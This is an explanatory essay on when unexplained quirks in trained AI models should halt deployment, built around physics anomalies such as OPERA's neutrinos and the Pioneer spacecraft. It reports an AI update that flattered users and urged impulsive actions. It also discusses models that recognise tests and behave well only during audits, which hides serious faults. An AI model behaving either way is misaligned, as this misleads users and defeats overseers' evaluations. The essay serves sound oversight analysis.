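# Which unexplained quirks in trained models deserve to halt deployment

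## What an unexplained quirk is and what halting a deployment means

A quirk is a behaviour in a trained AI model that its developers did not intend and cannot yet explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, from late 2025, successive OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, which amused or annoyed people but had little other effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that the updated model was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway.

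A reviewer who ranked the two by how clearly they showed up in the data would have wrongly worried more about the goblins than about the GPT-4o update. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after one release, which was easy to measure. The only warning sign for the GPT-4o update beforehand was that some testers felt uneasy about it, while the formal tests and the trial with users looked good.

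Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, observed that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to pin down what is off about them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, said that the model "still has quirks that people will run into" (Fortune, 2026). A developer that halted deployment for every quirk would release very little. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong".

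### From training to release

Quirks arise because nobody writes out a model's behaviour as rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a model learns from data. When it makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, so that it does better. The model first trains on large amounts of general text (pretraining), and then examples and rewards shape how it behaves (post-training). Researchers still poorly understand how the resulting model works internally.

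OpenAI describes its post-training in two steps. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which its responses to prompts are scored using a set of reward signals and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The signals measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting model. Developers also test many small adjustments separately before combining them in one model for launch, so the separate tests don't show how the combined model behaves.

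According to the same account, before a launch OpenAI runs automated tests on fixed sets of questions, has experienced staff talk with the model at length, checks for dangerous behaviour, and gives the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions. Lambert put the total at hundreds of signals. In 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and invented facts were used more to track progress. Lambert explained the GPT-4o decision by saying that researchers are trained to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and that people easily assume a long list of measurements is complete.

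OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and that OpenAI will stop training or withhold release if the evidence is insufficient. Internal deployment can give a model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI regards the move out of isolation as a large change in risk.

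Developers often give a limited group access to a model after staff have used it and before general release. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes a small group of customers who try a new model on their own work for some days before the public gets it. The limits can be much tighter, as in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected companies. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic did this because it feared the model could power cyberattacks before software makers had tested their defences. OpenAI planned a similar preview of GPT-5.6 at the request of the US government, according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic's Invasion of Slack*.

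| Stage | Who uses the model | What stopping involves |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Ending a training or testing job |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | Taking the model away from staff |
| Limited access | Selected customers or partners | Ending the preview, or postponing wider release |
| General release | Anyone | Returning all users to an earlier version |

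The last row assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall such a model. A developer can therefore halt an open-weight release only before launch.

### Between shipping and stopping

A developer that finds an unexplained quirk has several options short of abandoning the model, the mildest of which is delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), although no incident had prompted this. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research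 on more capable successors. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to investigate the quirk.

Restricting access limits how many people a fault can reach, but also how much the developer learns, since a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations may never appear in a small preview. Monitoring lets use continue while software or staff watch for trouble. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI monitors all use of its frontier models during research and internal deployment, and that a central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But developers have to specify what a monitor should look for, which is hard when they can only describe a behaviour as "slightly off".

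Other responses change what users receive. The quickest is a patch to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. OpenAI used such patches against both the goblins and the flattery. A patch can go out in hours, but it doesn't change the weights, so the tendency remains. OpenAI even published a short command that programmers could use to remove the anti-goblin instructions and bring the goblins back. Retraining can remove the cause if the developer knows it, but it is slow and produces a new model that needs testing afresh. A rollback returns users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours in the GPT-4o case, and it requires an earlier version that the developer still trusts.

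From here on, a halt means stopping a release, or withdrawing a model from internal or public use, until a stated condition is met. A delay has no such condition and can end with nothing learned. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory testing period before a developer may use a new model internally, which could last a fixed number of days or until the developer meets some condition. The version annawang favours starts at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models begin to show problems that short tests miss.

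Existing rules only partly help a reviewer decide whether to halt a deployment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting as a common element of developers' policies. Typically, the condition is that a dangerous capability has emerged before the safeguards against it are ready. A habit of flattery is hardly a capability, so such a policy may not cover it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, is broader. Signatories agree to run lighter evaluations at chosen points in a model's life, to carry out a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market, and to add safeguards and reassess if the risk is unacceptable. These commitments still leave open how to judge the risk of a quirk that nobody understands.

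### Three outcomes

An investigation may find that a quirk is an artifact, a harmless real quirk or a serious fault. An artifact comes from the measurement, the analysis or the serving software (the programs that run the model for its users), not from the model. A bug in serving software can still hurt users and needs repair, but retraining will not fix it. A harmless real quirk is a property of the model that does no significant damage and is not a sign of any. A serious fault is a property that would cause significant harm if the model were released, or that is a sign of such a property. Both definitions cover signs of harm because a trivial habit can be the visible part of a training error that does damage elsewhere.

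In physics, an anomaly is an observation that departs from what the accepted theory predicts. It turns out to be either an error or a discovery. An error may come from the instrument, chance, or the calculation of the prediction. If none of these explains the gap, the theory is wrong or incomplete. Even a small gap then matters, because the theory was supposed to hold without exception.

A quirk is an anomaly in a model, but what it departs from is much looser than a theory in physics. It may be the developers' intentions, the behaviour of earlier versions, or a general sense of how such a model ought to act. Nobody has a theory that predicts a model's choice of metaphors, for example, so real departures are common and most of them disprove nothing. Proving that a quirk is real therefore rules out only the first of the three possibilities, whereas in physics such proof would end the argument.

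### Sigma, base rates and odds

The standard statistical tools divide along the same line. Some help to decide whether an effect is real, and others whether it matters.

Sigma is one standard deviation of the scatter that chance alone would produce. Suppose earlier versions of a model sided with the user on half of a large set of disputed questions, and a new version does so on 5,150 out of 10,000. With an even chance on each question, the expected count is 5,000 and sigma is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50, so the result is 3 sigma above the expected count. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least that high by chance alone, is about 0.00135, or one in 740. By convention, particle physicists require 5 sigma, a p-value of about one in 3.5 million, before they announce a discovery.

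A p-value is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if only chance were at work. It is easy to misread as the probability that the effect is a fluke. It also doesn't measure how important the effect is. If the same test ran on a million questions and the model again sided with the user on 51.5% of them, the result would reach 30 sigma, but the model would be no more flattering than before. A systematic error in the test would also produce a high sigma, because sigma accounts only for random scatter.

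To judge whether a quirk matters, a reviewer needs a base rate: how often anomalies of this kind have proved serious, before considering the details of the present case. The details then enter through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the quirk is serious than if it is not. Bayes' rule joins the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

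Take some invented figures. Suppose one quirk in 50 proves serious, so that the prior odds are 1 to 49. Several testers now report, independently, that the model feels wrong, and suppose that such reports accompany 60% of serious faults and 6% of everything else. The likelihood ratio is 10 and the posterior odds are 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. Next, auditors look for a serious fault and find nothing. If 40% of serious faults would slip past them, and 80% of the other cases would get a clean result, the ratio is 0.5, the odds fall to 5 to 49, and the probability is about 9%. (Multiplying a second time is legitimate only if the audit is separate evidence and does not repeat what the testers noticed.)

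The 3-sigma result hardly changes these odds. It is strong evidence against chance, but a harmless real quirk would be about as likely to produce it as a serious fault, so the likelihood ratio between the two is near 1. The testers' vague unease may change the odds much more, even though it has no sigma value.

### Where the comparison with physics is weak

Developers can rerun and alter a model to see whether a quirk goes away, whereas physicists cannot change the properties of an electron to investigate an anomaly. A developer can ask a model the same question a thousand times, reword one sentence of it, swap the serving software, or retrain without a reward suspected of causing the quirk. This ought to make quirks easier to explain than most physical anomalies, and it leaves developers less excuse for shipping a model with a quirk that nobody has examined.

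The models under study also keep changing. Each training run produces different weights, so an explanation that was right for one version may fail for its successor. Physicists don't have this problem with electrons, which are all alike, so a result from one laboratory should hold in the next. Base rates also go out of date, because a tally from last year's models describes systems that developers trained differently and that people used for different work.

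Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that over the preceding year it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, which could allow dangerous capabilities to go unnoticed before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem alongside external validity, which is whether test results carry over to real use. Evaluation awareness has no equivalent in a particle detector, and it can change the arithmetic above. The clean audit halved the odds because only 40% of serious faults would have gone undetected. If models that recognise the audit behave well during it, and 80% of serious faults go undetected, a clean result is as likely with a serious fault as without one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability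 of a serious fault stays at 17%.

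## Physics anomalies that turned out to be errors

An anomaly can pass the 5-sigma threshold for a discovery and still be an error. In 2011, neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, a 6-sigma result caused by a badly connected cable. Two spacecraft slowed down more than expected, an anomaly of more than 6 sigma caused by their own heat. A sigma figure can account for random scatter and the errors physicists have estimated, but not for a cause they have overlooked or wrongly dismissed. A developer that holds back a model to investigate a quirk can get some idea of what to expect from how physicists found such causes and how long it took.

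### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

OPERA, a detector in the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, recorded neutrinos, particles that hardly ever interact with matter, from a beam that the CERN laboratory in Geneva sent through 730 km of rock. In September 2011, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues) reported that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have in a vacuum. The random error was 6.9 ns and the estimated systematic error 7.4 ns. Together they come to √(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 ns, putting the result 6.0 sigma from zero. According to relativity, the neutrinos should have been slower than light by less than one part in 10¹⁹.

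An ordinary GPS receiver is accurate only to about 100 ns, so the team installed matching high-precision receivers and caesium atomic clocks at both ends. They measured the distance to within 20 cm. Protons struck the target at CERN in bursts lasting 10,500 ns, and nobody could tell which proton had produced which neutrino. The team therefore compared the shape of the bursts with the arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos and looked for the time shift that best lined up the two.

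An earlier observation already gave reason to doubt OPERA's result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star reached Earth so close to the expected time that their speed could differ from that of light by at most two parts in a billion. OPERA's neutrinos appeared to exceed the speed of light by about 12,000 times that limit. The star's neutrinos had far less energy, so an effect that grew with energy might have reconciled the two results, but OPERA's data gave no clear sign of one. The less energetic neutrinos appeared to arrive 53 ns early and the more energetic ones 67 ns early, each with a random error of almost 20 ns. The team offered no theoretical explanation and kept looking for a mistake.

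Their first check was to repeat the measurement with a different beam. For two weeks from 22 October 2011, CERN sent bunches about 3 ns long and 524 ns apart, so that the team could match each neutrino with its bunch. OPERA detected 20 usable neutrinos, and *A History of Disasters* (Barlow, 2025), a lecture on false discoveries, recounts that they still appeared to arrive early. This showed that the statistical method was not the cause. But the new run used the same clock and the same cable, so it reproduced their errors.

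The cable was an 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface down to OPERA's master clock. The team had timed it in 2006 and again, by another method, in 2007, and got 40,996 ns both times, with an error of 1 ns. Giacomelli (2012), a member of the team, recalls in *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* that they could not time it again until the beam stopped at the end of 2011. In early December, they found that the signal took 73 ns longer. By mid-February they had traced the delay to a connector that did not sit properly. As Barlow explains, a bad optical connection lets through less light, whereas a bad electrical one either works or doesn't. With less light, the voltage from the light sensor rises more slowly and takes longer to reach the level that triggers the clock. This delay made OPERA's clock run late,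 so every neutrino seemed to arrive early.

Correcting for the cable took 73 ns off an early arrival of about 61 ns, which left the neutrinos 12 ns late. That made them noticeably slower than light, which was also hard to believe. Giacomelli describes a discussion in which a young colleague hoped aloud that there was no second error, but a few days later a group from Strasbourg found one. OPERA's electronics gave the same test signal a different time depending on when in the recording cycle it arrived, because the master clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. Over each 0.6-second cycle, the error grew from zero to 0.6 s × 0.124 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 74 ns. It made neutrinos look late, so it had offset part of the cable's effect. With both corrections, the neutrinos were early by 6.5 ns, with a random error of 7.4 ns and a systematic error of about 8 ns, which is consistent with the speed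 of light.

Cosmic rays provided a check that didn't depend on the neutrino beam or the distance to CERN. They produce muons, heavier relatives of the electron, and about two muons a week travelled almost horizontally through both OPERA and LVD, another detector at Gran Sasso. If both clocks were right, the time between the two signals should have stayed the same. It shifted in August 2008, stayed wrong until the end of 2011, and returned to its 2007 value once the team had reconnected the cable. The fault had therefore affected every neutrino in the analysis. Because so few muons crossed both detectors, the comparison took months.

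ICARUS, a third detector in the same laboratory, also contradicted the early arrival. Barlow dates the retraction to March 2012. In May, eight months after the announcement, CERN provided two more weeks of short bunches. This time the team used a faster light sensor, monitored the fibre and the oscillator, and also timed the neutrinos with a second system. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) reported an early arrival of 0.6 ns, with a random error of 0.4 ns and a systematic error of 3.0 ns. Timing the fibre again in 2009 would have prevented the original error, but more runs with the same equipment would never have revealed the fault.

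### The heat of the Pioneer spacecraft

Unlike OPERA's early neutrinos, which were an artifact, the force on the Pioneer spacecraft was real. NASA launched Pioneer 10 and 11 out of the solar system in the early 1970s, and engineers tracked them by radio, since a craft's speed changes the frequency of its signal. The frequencies drifted away from the predictions as if something were pulling both craft back towards the Sun. *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly* (Turyshev, Toth and colleagues, 2012) gives the extra acceleration as (8.74 ± 1.33) × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². This is only about a ten-billionth of gravity at the Earth's surface, but it is 6.6 times its uncertainty. Several groups confirmed the drift, and many physicists saw it as a breakdown of the accepted law of gravity, while others proposed dark matter.

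Heat came up as an explanation almost at once. Each craft drew its power from decaying plutonium, which gave off about 2,580 watts at launch. Radiation carries momentum, so a craft that radiates more heat on one side gets a tiny push the other way:

acceleration = excess power radiated in one direction / (mass × speed of light)

Modenini and Tortora (2013), in *Pioneer 10 and 11 orbit determination analysis shows no discrepancy*, point out that a craft of about 250 kg could produce the whole Pioneer anomaly by radiating only about 60 watts more heat in one direction than in the opposite one, little more than 2% of the heat on board.

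The physicists who first reported the Pioneer anomaly, in 1998, had considered heat as a cause and dismissed it. A year later, the physicist Katz argued that heat reflecting off the back of the antenna, together with heat from the electronics, would be enough to explain the anomaly, but they disputed this too. One objection was that plutonium loses half its heat in 88 years, while the anomaly seemed constant. But the early analyses of Pioneer 10 covered only 1987 to 1998, when the plutonium lost only about 8% of its heat. A later study found that the data from those years were compatible with a slow decline as well as with a constant anomaly.

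Turyshev and colleagues recovered the complete telemetry of both craft (the temperature and power readings sent back to Earth), along with design documents and more tracking data. A slowly weakening acceleration fitted the longer tracking record better than a constant one. They then built a computer model of how heat flowed through Pioneer 10. No digital drawings existed for a craft designed forty years earlier, so they entered the coordinates of some 3,300 surface elements from blueprints. The model reproduced the known heat output of the generators to within 1%. The push it predicted was about 80% of the push in the tracking data, with the generators contributing 35 percentage points and the electronics 45.

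The missing 20% was within the uncertainty of about 26%, which arose mostly because nobody knew how the generators' paint had aged in sunlight. That result alone did not show that heat explained the whole anomaly, since the uncertainty left room for another force a fifth as large. Modenini and Tortora tested for such a force with their own heat model and data from both craft. Without heat, the Pioneer 10 tracking data required an extra acceleration of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². With heat included, they fitted a further constant acceleration and got (0.18 ± 0.44) × 10⁻¹⁰ or (0.83 ± 0.52) × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², depending on how they divided the data. For Pioneer 11, the fitted value was slightly negative. Adding this acceleration did not improve the fit in any of these cases.

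Modenini and Tortora also explained two features that had made the Pioneer anomaly look stranger. Pioneer 11 had shown no extra acceleration before it reached Saturn, which suggested that the effect began at a certain distance. But on that stretch, the pressure of sunlight was roughly ten times stronger than the push from the spacecraft's own heat, so the data could not have revealed the effect. Pioneer 10's acceleration also seemed to vary over the year. Because the tracking data were noisiest when the craft appeared close to the Sun in the sky, they attributed this variation to charged particles from the Sun disturbing the radio signal.

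These analyses came fourteen years after the first report. Somebody had proposed the right explanation after one year, but physicists lacked the data to tell heat from new physics. In a similar case from Barlow's history, a distortion in a 1985 experiment suggested a new neutrino with a mass of 17 keV. A few other groups confirmed it, but many did not. Physicists gave it up in 1993, after tracing the effect to electrons losing energy in a piece of aluminium foil. In both cases the instruments had recorded something real, but the physicists' description of their equipment was incomplete. A model's quirk may likewise be real and come from an ordinary part of its training that the developers had not taken into account.

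### Particles that vanished with more data

Protons and neutrons consist of three quarks, and physicists saw no obvious reason why a particle could not contain four quarks and an antiquark. In 2003, four experiments reported signs of such a particle, a pentaquark called the Θ⁺. They saw a peak, meaning more events than expected, at about 1.6 times the mass of a proton. In *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, Junk and Lyons (2021) put the significance of these results at 4 to 5 sigma and count six more positive experiments over the next couple of years. Some of the physicists involved won national prizes.

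The evidence for the Θ⁺ particle would have been overwhelming if chance had been the only possible source of error. The probability of a 4-sigma fluke is about 3 in 100,000, so the probability of four independent ones is around 10⁻¹⁸. But other experiments, many with far more events, did not find the particle. Physicists continued at least one of the original experiments with the same reaction and beam energy, and could not find it again. According to Barlow, the Θ⁺ was effectively discredited by 2006.

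Junk and Lyons suggest several reasons for the false peaks, including bad luck. Some teams had poorly estimated the background (the ordinary events that would occur at that mass anyway), and some had used poor methods to calculate the significance. Researchers had also chosen which events to keep, and where to look for the peak, after seeing the data. Anyone who tries several selections and keeps the one with the tallest peak will, on average, overstate its significance. Once the first team had published a mass, the others also knew where to expect a peak. Barlow notes that the confirming experiments disagreed about the exact mass, as one would expect if each had picked out a different fluctuation near the published value.

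An older case in his lecture shows how selection can also work across laboratories. In 1967 physicists reported, at more than 6 sigma, that the peak of a particle called the A2 meson was split in two. Others confirmed the split in 1969, and by 1971 it had gone. Barlow blames creative selection of events and a bandwagon effect, in which experiments that saw no split did not publish. A count of confirmations therefore means little unless one also knows how many people looked and found nothing. (Pentaquarks do exist, as it happens. An experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider found some in 2015, but they are much heavier than the Θ⁺ and consist of different quarks.)

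The Large Hadron Collider produced a false alarm in the same year. Two of its experiments, ATLAS and CMS, recorded slightly more pairs of photons (particles of light) than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV, about 800 times that of a proton. Barlow gives the significance as 3.6 sigma in ATLAS and 2.6 sigma in CMS. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, reports that the excess prompted about 500 publications on the supposed particle. The excess disappeared around six months later, when both teams analysed a larger dataset.

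Nobody had predicted a particle at 750 GeV. The teams had searched a wide range of masses, and an excess anywhere in it would have attracted attention. This raises the chance of a false alarm by what physicists call the trials factor. At any one mass chosen in advance, chance produces an excess of 3.6 sigma about once in 6,300 tries. If the range held, say, 100 separate places where an excess could appear, the chance of finding one that large somewhere would be about 1.6%, or little more than 2 sigma. The second excess made the case stronger, since people already knew from ATLAS where to look in the CMS data. But the collider's experiments run a huge number of searches, and a few coincidences of this size are bound to turn up among them.

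Fowlie argues that the 5-sigma rule only partly worked. Neither team announced a discovery, but hundreds of theorists acted as if one were likely, and he says something similar happens every year. He partly blames p-values, which usually make the evidence look stronger than it is. If an effect and its absence are equally likely beforehand, a p-value of 0.05 still leaves at least about a 30% chance that there is no effect. The harm in this case was some wasted effort, since physicists could simply wait for more data. Junk and Lyons observe that delaying a discovery doesn't change the laws of physics, whereas delays in a drug trial affect people's lives. A developer with a launch date has less freedom to wait than a physicist, but can often collect a larger sample in hours.

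### A prediction that moved

A muon acts as a tiny magnet whose strength depends on a number called g. In the simplest theory g is exactly 2, but short-lived particles that appear and vanish around the muon make it slightly larger, and physicists express the excess as a = (g − 2)/2. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicts a, so a gap between prediction and measurement could come from an undiscovered particle. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) recall in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* that such a gap persisted for twenty years and that better measurements seemed only to strengthen it.

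The measurements have held up. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports the final result from the Fermilab laboratory, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025) gives the world average for the muon's anomalous magnetic moment, which also includes an earlier American experiment, as 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 in units of 10⁻¹¹.

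What changed was the prediction. Its most troublesome term, hadronic vacuum polarisation, is the contribution of short-lived particles made of quarks. Physicists used to infer it from measurements of collisions between electrons and positrons. The alternative is lattice QCD, which computes the term directly from the theory of quarks by simulating them on a grid of points in space and time. According to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), the collision data gave 6,931 ± 40 in 2020, while the lattice estimate of 2025 is 7,132 ± 61, in the same units. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, used the lattice value in a revised prediction. Putting the 2020 value back into their total shows how much depended on this one term:

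| Prediction of a | Value (10⁻¹¹) | Gap to the measured average |
|---|---|---|
| With the lattice term of 2025 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 38.5, or 0.6 sigma |
| With the collision-data term of 2020 | 116,591,832 ± 42 | 239.5, or about 5.4 sigma |

A 3% change in one term thus turns an apparent discovery into agreement between prediction and measurement. But the agreement is looser than it looks, because the prediction's uncertainty has grown to several times the measurement's. A new particle that shifted the muon's magnetism by 50 of these units would currently go unnoticed.

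The disagreement also partly remains, since the lattice calculations and the older collision data cannot both be right. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice determination of the higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution*, used the lattice method to calculate a smaller, related term. Their result is 1.4 sigma below the 2025 estimate, but 4.6 sigma away from values based on collision data that predate a recent experiment called CMD-3. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) likewise describes the muon puzzle as apparently settled, but in a way that conflicts with other experiments. A wrong prediction is the most likely explanation for the muon anomaly, but it won't be proven until someone explains that conflict. Expectations about a model can be wrong in the same way. If a faulty test made the previous version look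 more cautious than it was, a new version that behaves identically will seem to have become reckless.

### Trains at LEP

The Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP), which CERN ran before the Large Hadron Collider, measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson very precisely. The measurement depended on the energy of the beams, and therefore on the magnetic field that steered them. Bailey (2016) relates in *Not Normal* that for the first five years nobody considered that local trains might affect it. Better monitoring then showed unexpected variations in the field. After much investigation, physicists found that current was leaking from an electric railway line and flowing through the metal pipe that held the beams.

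The physicists discovered the trains' influence because they had begun to record the magnetic field more closely, not because the mass of the Z boson looked wrong. Bailey explains that a small hidden influence is unlikely to be noticed as long as it shifts the result by less than the expected uncertainty. Checking a list of known sources of error would not have revealed the trains either, because nobody had listed them. The usual defence is to repeat a measurement at other times and places and with other instruments, but this reveals a hidden influence only if the repetition changes that influence. This is why OPERA's run with short bunches failed to reveal the error. Researchers can never change all their equipment, methods, theory and staff between two measurements, so Bailey concludes that they can never be certain they have found every influence that matters.

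## Physics anomalies that turned out to be real

Some anomalies remain after scientists have checked their instruments and calculations and ruled out every ordinary influence they can think of. In the cases below, the accepted account of nature was missing a planet, a theory of gravity, a gas, a property of neutrinos, or a class of astronomical objects. The effects ranged from a shift too small for the naked eye to a radio burst about a trillion times as energetic as the brightest known pulses. Scientists could not have used size alone to tell these effects from errors such as OPERA's measurement of neutrinos arriving early.

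| Anomaly | Size | Explanation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus off its predicted course | 50–100 arcseconds | An unseen planet, Neptune | Over 40 years |
| Mercury's orbit turning too fast | 43 arcseconds per century | General relativity | 56 years |
| Nitrogen from air too heavy | 0.5% | An unknown gas, argon | About 3 years |
| Too few neutrinos from the Sun | About two thirds missing | Neutrinos that change type | 34 years |
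| A radio burst from far outside our galaxy | About a trillion times the energy of known pulses | A new class of source, still poorly understood | 10 years to trace one to a galaxy |

An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds wide.

### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but astronomers had already recorded it 17 times, mistaking it for a star. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) recounts that no single orbit fit both the old and the new observations. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of the planet's motion, blamed the older observers, but the newest observations soon departed from his tables too. Other astronomers proposed that a comet had struck Uranus, that it had a heavy moon, or that a thin medium was slowing it down. None of these ideas fit the data. A few people wondered whether gravity followed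 a different law so far from the Sun.

*Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) describes how the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier first recalculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus and reprocessed the old observations himself. The gap between the predicted and observed positions of Uranus shrank, but it was still larger than the errors of observation. Le Verrier regarded a change in the law of gravity as a last resort, because closer study had always disproved such proposals. He turned instead to the possibility of an unseen planet, assumed that it was about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, and calculated where it had to be.

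On 23 September 1846, the day Le Verrier's letter reached Berlin, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune less than a degree from its predicted position. Much of the predicted orbit was wrong. Le Verrier had put the planet's average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's, when the true figure is 30, and its mass at twice the true value. The two errors partly cancelled, since a heavier planet farther away exerts a similar pull.

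Le Verrier then returned to an older problem, the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) lists the contributions to this movement in arcseconds per century. Astronomers observe 5,599.7, of which 5,025.6 come from the slow wobble of the Earth's axis and 531.5 from the pull of the other planets. The remainder is 42.6 ± 0.9, about 45 sigma from zero.

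In 1859, Le Verrier calculated that the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun was advancing 38 arcseconds per century more than theory predicted. He used 21 timings of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun, going back to 1697, and correcting for this excess made all of them fit to within a second. He considered making Venus a tenth heavier, but that would have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis too much. So he inferred that there was unseen matter between Mercury and the Sun, as he had earlier inferred Neptune from the motion of Uranus.

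Le Verrier himself saw a difficulty with a single planet. PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* explains that a planet halfway between Mercury and the Sun would have needed roughly Mercury's mass, and somebody should have seen it during a total eclipse. He therefore preferred a group of small bodies. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had seen a dot cross the Sun nine months earlier. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, questioned him for an hour and came away convinced. Within a week he had calculated an orbit, and by February 1860 the planet had been named Vulcan.

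Chapman (2001), in *Le Verrier*, describes the astronomer as "flushed by his success" with Neptune, and Britain's Royal Astronomical Society hailed a "second triumphant conclusion" to his theoretical work. Yet the dot that Lescarbault reported crossing the Sun was far too small to account for Mercury's motion. According to a University of St Andrews history, Emmanuel Liais said he had been watching the Sun at the same moment through a telescope twice as powerful, and denied that anything had crossed it. In spring 1860, observers in Australia and India watched for a predicted crossing and saw nothing. Astronomers attributed this to a rough orbit and kept looking. Searches of old records turned up more than ten earlier "sightings", as they had for real planets. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) reports that the search for Vulcan was still part of the reason for eclipse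 expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908.

It was reasonable to think of a planet first, but Neptune was a single precedent, and *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) notes that it remains the only planet in the solar system discovered from its effect on other orbits. The precedent did most harm by making failed searches easy to excuse. Suppose astronomers had started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of Vulcan, and that each search had an even chance of finding it if it existed. Every failure should have halved the odds. After four failures they would have been 9 to 16, a probability of 36%, and after ten the probability would have been below 1%. Explaining away each failure amounts to using a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

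Changing the law of gravity was not easy either. In Newton's theory, the force falls with the square of the distance. Asaph Hall showed that an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would account for Mercury, but the same exponent gave wrong results for other planets. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity solved the problem without adjusting anything to fit Mercury:

advance per orbit = 6πGM / (c²p)

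Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, and p a length of about 55.5 million km that depends on the size and shape of Mercury's orbit. The formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds per century, and the explanation Le Verrier had considered a last resort was correct in this case.

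### The weight of nitrogen

The British physicist Lord Rayleigh measured the density of nitrogen prepared in two ways. In the first, hot copper removed the oxygen from air. In the second, he bubbled the air through ammonia, whose hydrogen then combined with the oxygen. The nitrogen from the ammonia method was lighter by one part in a thousand. In an 1892 letter to *Nature*, *Density of Nitrogen*, Rayleigh asked chemists for help and reported his checks for impurities. Leftover oxygen could have made the first gas too heavy, but only if it made up about 1% of the gas, and he could detect none. Hydrogen could have made the second gas too light, so he added hydrogen to nitrogen before the purifying stage. The density did not change, which showed that his apparatus was removing the hydrogen.

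Three years later, Rayleigh admitted in *Argon* that he had at first regarded the difference "only with disgust and impatience". He had come to believe that one should "magnify a small discrepancy with a view to finding out the explanation", although the natural instinct is to try to get rid of it. In his ammonia method, only about a seventh of the nitrogen came from the ammonia and the rest from the air. When he replaced the air with pure oxygen, all the nitrogen came from the ammonia, and the difference grew about fivefold, to half a percent.

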